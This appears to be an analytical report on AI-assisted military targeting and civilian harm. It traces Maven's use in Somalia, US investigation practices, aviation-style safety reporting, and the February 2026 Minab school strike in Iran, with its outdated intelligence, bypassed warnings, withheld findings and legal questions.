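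The larger difficulty is that much else changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths without AI. Maven may have contributed by finding more targets, which was one of its purposes, but the study can't separate Maven's effect from the effects of the other changes.

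The counts also have weaknesses. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* states that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the pre-2019 information. It gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The study's minimum for just four of those years is 104, so the study probably includes claims that the total of 91 leaves out. Airwars rates a claim as "fair" when it has at least two credible sources. The Intercept (2020) reported that only 31 of 61 alleged incidents had that rating or confirmation from the US military. According to an analysis on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, Airwars' data can mislead people about trends in US strikes if it is presented without careful caveats.

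A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was critical to protecting civilians. The study found no evidence that early Maven protected civilians, but a proper test would compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes from the same months that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI and may not always know.

Outsiders now have less information because US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025. By December 3, 2026, the command had acknowledged 106 airstrikes in Somalia that year, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026).

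### What more than 200 investigations showed

Armed forces have a legal duty to investigate suspected war crimes, but an investigation can satisfy that duty without helping anyone fix a system. The best public evidence on how US investigations work is a February 2020 study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute. Over two years, researchers reviewed more than 200 investigations into civilian harm that US Central Command had released under the Freedom of Information Act. *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School*, a Just Security article by two people who worked on the study, sets out its findings.

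The military often relied on flawed or outdated records when investigating strikes, as it sometimes had when planning them. Investigators rarely visited the site or sought out witnesses and survivors, and they were highly skeptical of evidence from journalists and civil society groups. If a database still lists a flour warehouse as a rocket store, an investigator who checks the strike against that database won't find the mistake. Talking to a driver who survived the strike would be more likely to reveal it.

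Many investigators came from other duties and so lacked training in interviewing or in civilian harm. Their commander's attitude also affected what they looked into. One retired service member told the researchers that the command environment shapes "what the commander deems worthy of inquiry."

The study covers only investigations that one command released, and its findings predate the Pentagon's rule changes. But a study that the Pentagon commissioned from RAND, a research organization, similarly found in January 2022 that the department relied on incomplete data.

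Most reports of harm never reach a full investigation. Staff first check whether US forces were operating at the reported time and place. If so, they assess whether it is "more likely than not" that a US operation harmed civilians, and many cases end there. An engineer needs to know why the error happened, but a file closed at this stage may not record the reason.

Even a full investigation can fail to identify problems with procedures. A Pentagon inquiry into a 2018 drone strike in Somalia acknowledged that the strike had killed a woman and a child but found that the military had followed its standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023). That finding may clear the people involved, but it should also have led someone to ask what was wrong with procedures that allowed these deaths.

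External evidence has sometimes succeeded where internal review failed. Local sources alleged that a US strike in Syria in March 2019 killed at least 160 civilians. According to Airwars, the US-led coalition twice rejected the claim as "non-credible" and reopened the case only after widespread media attention. Military Times' *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* describes how reviews of mistaken strikes in Syria then helped bring about new Pentagon rules on civilian harm. Those rules instruct investigators to consider outside sources. In August 2026, after Airwars had documented the US bombing campaign in Yemen strike by strike, the Pentagon accepted that two attacks in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026).

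An institution can therefore learn from people it did not believe at first, but it learns slowly. The new rules came more than four years after the 2019 strike, and a supplier may replace a detector many times in that period.

### Blame and learning

Investigators often want the same witness to help them both correct the system and decide whom to discipline. They want Holm to explain that night-shift analysts never open the intercepts because there isn't time, but they may also recommend punishing analysts who don't open them, so Holm would be wise to say little. The Just Security article says each investigation should recommend discipline where someone broke the rules and identify lessons for the future. Both are necessary, but a single interview may not achieve both.

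The aviation industry has worked on this problem for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

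The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a national reporting program the following year. Pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over the collection of reports in 1976. NASA removes names before it shares what it has learned. If a pilot files a report within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation, although it can still record the violation. The program's protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

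The US military already separates safety investigations from legal ones after serious crashes of its own aircraft. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders are not allowed to use statements made under that promise to discipline anyone. Other investigators gather evidence for legal purposes. Senator Kelly's proposed repository of AI incidents would bring part of this approach to targeting.

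A promise of protection may produce fewer error reports from targeting staff than it has in aviation, because targeting staff have weaker reasons of their own to report. Analysts who keep quiet about a confusing display are usually in no danger themselves, whereas a pilot could die because of a confusing chart that he or she didn't report. A force can also go years without learning that it bombed the wrong building, while an airline can't overlook a crash.

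Critics can also object that protection shields wrongdoing. An officer who recklessly lowered the cutoff could file a report the next morning and claim immunity. An armed force could put every embarrassing fact into a confidential safety file, so that the victims' families could never see the only honest account of a strike. This danger is greater in war than in aviation, because the force controls most of the evidence and the people it harmed usually have no say in the inquiry.

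Narrow protection would answer much of this objection. A force could protect voluntary reports of near misses, such as an alert on a school that an analyst caught in time, because these reveal the system's weaknesses before anyone dies. After a death, it could keep a witness's safety statement out of disciplinary proceedings but leave the automatic log, images and messages open to investigators. The reckless officer would gain little from a confession, since the log would already contain the change in the cutoff. The force would also have to give families a separate account of what happened, as US aviation investigators do when they publish the probable cause of a crash.

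Under these rules, some useful testimony would be lost because people involved in a fatal strike would still fear what the log might reveal. That loss seems acceptable, because a force that learned well from its errors but could never punish recklessness would fix its software and leave in place the officers who misused it.

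## The Minab school strike, followed through the chain of decisions

On February 28, 2026, the first morning of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. US officials have told reporters that American forces fired it, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most public information about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials. Different news outlets may have spoken to the same people, so reports that agree may not be independent.

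The school lay in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had belonged to the base until it was fenced off and converted more than a decade ago, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The pupils, all civilians, included children of Guard officers and children from local families. February 28 was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. When staff heard about the first bombs, they phoned parents to collect their children. Amnesty International cites the provincial governor, who said the school was hit at 10:45, an hour after the attack on Iran began. Joseph Orenstein estimates in Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* that between 170 and 264 pupils were still there.

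Counts of the dead differ, partly because Iran shut down the internet that day and had published no list of names by July. The Associated Press gives the Iranian figure of 168 as the total, while Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives it as the number of children and adds 14 adults.

| Who counted | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital | At least 108 | Bodies on the first day, as a resident told Associated Press; the doctors thought the count too low |
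| O'Connor | 156, including 120 children | Press figure from November, with no source given |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | Names of 157 people: 123 children and 34 adults |
| Iranian state media, in Associated Press | 168 | State announcement |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | State announcement: 168 children and 14 adults |

Airwars has the best-supported count, 157 deaths, because its researchers identified each victim by name. All the children they identified were 13 or younger.

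### From an old label to an approved strike

People at several stages could have prevented the strike. No official finding supports any entry in this table. The last column shows how reliable each entry is.

| Link | Who could have stopped the strike | What they could have known | Source of the public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classification | Analysts who maintained the target database | A fence had separated the school from the base | Satellite images, plus anonymous officials on the database |
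| Note from 2019 | Managers of the intelligence systems | An analyst had recognized the change | Anonymous officials |
| No-strike list | Civilian-harm staff | The list was out of date | Wes Bryant, a named former official |
| Warnings | Senior commanders | Data on Iranian targets were years old | Anonymous sources |
| Maven's recommendation | Staff who reviewed it | How old the underlying evidence was | Press reports citing unnamed officials |
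| Last review | Central Command's reviewers | Newer images and public listings showed a school | Former officials, on usual practice |
| Approval | The commander | Nobody had recently verified the site | Anonymous sources |

The mistake began with how the US had classified the building. It was listed as part of an Iranian naval facility, although one source said it was listed as a factory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images from 2013 in which the school and the base shared one compound. Images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school.

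The military was using images about seven years old, according to New York Times reporting summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If that is right, the fence should already have been visible in them, and their age can't be the whole explanation. Somebody must also have kept the old label after the site changed.

The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. A US official similarly told Associated Press that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that word had not spread widely enough among the agencies. We don't know whether the analyst had the authority to change the entry, or told anyone who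 did.

Their managers had a better chance to prevent the error. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees it, is years behind schedule in replacing it. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never fed into MIDB. The managers probably knew nothing about this school, but they had more than five years' notice that their systems could lose this kind of information. American staff made much the same mistake in 1999, when outdated databases did not show that a target in Belgrade was the Chinese embassy.

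The no-strike list should have offered separate protection. Hegseth drastically cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Pentagon office that was updating the list, and the work stopped. Bryant, who joined the office in 2024 to lead its assessments of civilian harm, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. A former Pentagon official who asked not to be named called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

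The public evidence doesn't fully support that claim. The school had apparently been missing from the list for years before the cuts. Hegseth took office 13 months before the strike, and nobody has shown that the center's staff would have reached Minab in that time. Still, the cuts left far fewer people to check whether a building thought to be naval might be a school. An investigator could test the former official's claim by finding out whether the center had planned to recheck sites in Iran, and in what order.

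Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts calling for staff to verify old intelligence again, The New Arab reports. The most serious allegation, according to Cohen's reporting, is that senior commanders bypassed warnings that information on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said they did so for "expediency," in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If this is true, the commanders knew that their staff had not checked whether the building was still a naval site, although they did not know it was a school.

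Their best defense is that the warnings may have been too general. If the platform put the same alert on hundreds of old sites, nothing would have singled out Minab. But the US chose when to start this war, and the target was a building that would not move. If each check took 30 minutes, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. It's hard to argue that checking was not feasible unless it was far slower or the staff far smaller.

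Reviewers had another chance to catch the error shortly before the attack. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which draws on interviews with former military leaders, reports that people normally recheck planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours and can send anything suspicious for a computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison for Minab. A reviewer who saw only a recent image and the label "naval facility" had little reason to. Looking up the site would have been more useful, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

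US doctrine makes formal vetting by the intelligence agencies optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it before strikes on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It is not clear whether Central Command requested this vetting, though it did review its targets in some form before the war.

Press accounts do not name the officer who approved the strike. Adm. Brad Cooper led Central Command, which ran the campaign, but that does not show that he examined this target. Whoever approved it could have asked when someone had last confirmed what the building was. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.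 So the officer who approved the strike may have been relying on a profession that the military had neglected for two decades.

### What AI contributed

Officials have confirmed that Maven played a large part in the campaign. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. As with the February 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria, these statements describe the whole operation and do not establish what role Maven played in targeting any single building.

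Maven also reportedly recommended the Minab site, and O'Connor cites press reports, based on US officials, of an over-reliance on AI. Maven probably did not discover the site, because Albergotti's sources believed that the compound was on a target list the US had compiled over decades. The software may instead have ranked the old entry highly, matched it with a missile, or passed it to the next person. A high rank could have made a stale label look like a new assessment, and staff who trusted the ranking might have treated the label and the rank as separate pieces of evidence. Overconfidence could plausibly have contributed in this way, but this is an inference. The Pentagon has not released the recommendation or any record of how staff responded to it.

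Claude's role is even less certain. The Decoder states that the model, embedded in Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise found that a chatbot apparently had no decisive role in selecting the target.

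Palantir and Anthropic have said little that would show whether their software contributed to the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), but this is hard to evaluate while the Pentagon withholds the evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). His statement suggests that a supplier may be unable to find out whether its model contributed to a disaster. If Claude did summarize a file on the compound and left out evidence of the school, Anthropic might never learn of a fault that it was best placed to repair.

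Albergotti argues that people and databases were at fault, because analysts missed changes in the satellite pictures or failed to put public information about the school into the target database. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since software can compare images and search far more documents than a person can. He adds that the military has mostly designed its AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones already on a list. Officials told The New York Times in March that the mistake was probably ordinary human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

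Steven Feldstein emphasizes speed instead. He told O'Connor that mistakes are inevitable because operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind a target. He also warned that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software does so much to turn intelligence into recommendations. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* similarly concludes that analysts still need to know when to question a machine.

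A faster campaign can make more mistakes even if no single target is less reliable, because it strikes more targets. Suppose one in 200 entries on an old list has become a civilian site. A force that strikes 100 entries should expect 0.5 wrong strikes on average, and one that strikes 1,000 should expect five. To keep the number of wrong strikes the same, the larger campaign would need checks that cut its error rate to one in 2,000. If it drops some checks to keep up, wrong strikes will grow faster than the number of targets struck.

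The evidence for a database failure is much stronger, because satellite images and several news reports support it and the wrong label existed years before Maven reached Central Command's wartime planners. But a wrong entry causes deaths only if someone acts on it, so the failure to verify it also needs explaining. The reports of "expediency" suggest haste. They appeared in July, months after Albergotti's article and the officials' comments to The New York Times, so neither could reflect them.

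AI did not necessarily cause the haste. Commanders decided how many targets to strike on the first day, and they might have rushed with older tools too. But they could hardly have planned for 1,000 targets in a day if their tools had allowed only 100. The most reasonable reading of the evidence so far is that the wrong target came from an old human error, haste kept people from catching it, and AI made such a pace possible. Only the first of these claims is well established. To test the others, investigators would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target and whether commanders had cut that time because Maven produced targets faster.

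AI might also have prevented the strike. Experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times suggested automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person for review. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features like this and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing work can make the same error faster.

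### What happened to the explanation

According to Cohen, US military staff completed the first two phases of battle damage assessment within a week, and these indicated that the US had struck the school. Officials also soon knew how it had happened, according to one of CNN's sources, who said, "It was obviously old info."

President Trump's public statements did not reflect this. Hürriyet Daily News reported that he first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain, and then said he would accept the result of the Pentagon's inquiry. On March 9, after a video appeared to show a Tomahawk missile hitting a building near the school, he called the Tomahawk "very generic" and suggested that Iran might have used one. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. By then, more than a week had passed since the strike, so on Cohen's account the military already had evidence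 contradicting Trump.

Two days later, the press reported the preliminary finding. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* carries CNN's report that the military had accidentally hit the school while aiming at a Guard facility. The Pentagon assigned the full investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version of the report to the command in April.

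Central Command then kept it, and a US official told CNN that more time was needed to investigate because the failures went back years and involved many possible missteps. That is believable given how many people handled the target, but it doesn't explain why the command could not publish a partial account of what it already knew.

The third phase of battle damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries it out after a notable strike, Cohen's three sources said, but nobody had ordered it. The US official denied that this was improper, saying the independent investigation replaced the third phase and the two could not run together, though one source insisted they could have. The official has a point about independence, since the agency oversees the database that apparently contained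 the error. But a technical review of the intelligence is different from an investigation into who made a mistake, and could have started without it.

The sources suspected a political motive. A year earlier, the agency's assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. The White House was furious, and the agency's director, Gen. Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. One source said leaders did not want that to happen again. Analysts who remembered Kruse's dismissal would have had a reason not to volunteer for the next review, but nobody has publicly confirmed a political motive.

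The secrecy also kept the findings from people who could have used them. Central Command "locked down" the investigators' interviews with service members, so only a handful of officers could read them, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. US and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month, and some of those targets may have been chosen using database entries as old as the one for Minab. Central Command could have issued a short warning listing the kinds of entries to recheck without naming witnesses or assigning blame.

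Congress had little more success than the public in getting answers. In March, more than 120 Democratic members wrote to Hegseth about AI's role in the war and asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a war crime. By July 13, some two dozen Democratic senators had made another demand, writing that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting" of the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also told the Associated Press that Congress had received too little information and that he expected a full report.

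Hegseth said in June that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right." Trump said he had not read it and didn't think US forces were responsible. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but suggested, without evidence, that images of missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated. He doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. That doubt makes it easier for his own officials to withhold the findings of an inquiry they have nearly completed.

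In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would stay secret until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg story summarized in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also described the plan. The report had been nearly finished for months, but it had not appeared by early December, more than nine months after the strike. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

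Families in Minab could not easily turn to their own government either. A resident told Associated Press that all the victims' parents had to attend a state funeral, and that relatives feared retribution if they spoke out. Authorities reportedly detained people for trying to contact foreign media. Iran's negotiators named their team "Minab 168," after the official death toll. Iran has used the deaths as propaganda and the other government has withheld its account of them, so the families depend on journalists and groups like Airwars, who had no access to the site.

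### Whether the strike broke the law

Orenstein, writing in March, gave one of the earliest detailed legal analyses. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) quotes his conclusion that failing to keep verified, current intelligence before approving this strike was an "independent violation" of Article 57, the duty to take precautions. In his view, the US broke the law by not checking, even if everyone involved sincerely believed that the building was military. He stresses that a check was feasible because the building was a fixed site in an area the US could observe.

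This argument is strong against the state because the duty to verify binds the US as customary law. A defender could reply that individual officers acted reasonably on wrong information from the intelligence system, as in Belgrade. That may protect an aircrew or a ship's crew, but it doesn't protect the state, which is responsible for the whole system, or anyone who saw the warnings and chose to ignore them.

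Proportionality matters less here because, if the planners thought the building was an ordinary part of a naval base, they would have expected few civilian deaths. The weakness in their case is how they formed that expectation.

Human rights groups focused on possible crimes. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a war crimes investigation that would also examine whether the attackers should have known that they were hitting a school and that pupils and teachers would be inside that morning. Amnesty International (2026) described conditions under which the strike would amount to "recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack." It also called on Iran to move civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible. Iran may have put the children at risk by leaving a school next to a base, but a defender's failure does not release an attacker from its own duties.

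A UN fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. This standard requires enough reliable information to justify an investigation, which is much less than the proof a criminal court needs. The finding does not identify a guilty person, but it can still put pressure on the US to explain itself, since the US could publish evidence against the finding if it believes the finding is wrong.

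*The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, November 2026) begins a two-part analysis by examining whether the available evidence shows a violation of humanitarian law. It makes sense to separate this question from individual guilt, because the US can have violated Article 57 through a bad system that hundreds of people maintained together, even if none of them had the state of mind required for a war crime conviction.

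A prosecutor would probably start with the commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings. Recklessness could be enough under *Galić*, though not under the US military's usual reading. The prosecutor would also have to show what the warning for this site contained. A warning that read "Last confirmed in 2013" would be much better evidence of recklessness than a general notice that data on Iran might be old. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note and anyone who read it would be important witnesses.

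There may be no court willing and able to hear the case. Neither the US nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for this war, but that would also expose Iranian forces to investigation. The Security Council could refer the case to the court, but the US has a veto. An American court-martial is possible, but it would depend on the same military that has held the report since April.

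### What a better model explanation could have changed

If Maven did recommend the site, an explanation of its output could have helped most at the last review and at approval. A useful explanation would have shown the reviewer that the recommendation depended on a single database entry, when someone had last confirmed that entry, and that the site would not have ranked as a target without it. This would have given the reviewer a specific reason to look for newer evidence, and the fence, the separate entrance and the business listing could all have been found. It might also have reduced overconfidence by making clear that the software's rank and the database's label were one piece of evidence. A heatmap showing which part of the compound mattered would have been of little use, because the building existed and only its label was wrong.

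A clearer warning might also have failed. Commanders had reportedly already set aside warnings that their data were old, to save time. A warning about this building, rather than Iranian targets in general, would have been harder to dismiss, but it could not have given anyone time to respond. To ensure that time, the platform would have had to block an unverified target until a named officer recorded a reason for overriding the warning. This is a rule about who may approve a strike, and the military could adopt it with or without AI.

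Software can list only the sources it receives, and the tool that held the 2019 note was not connected to the target database. Even a completely faithful model explanation would therefore have omitted the note from the one person who had noticed the school. An explanation also could not, by itself, have corrected the old label, done the work of the staff who had been updating the no-strike list, or made commanders choose a slower first day. After the strike, a saved explanation would have helped establish what the reviewers saw, but investigators seem to have learned a great deal without one, and Central Command did not release their report to the public.
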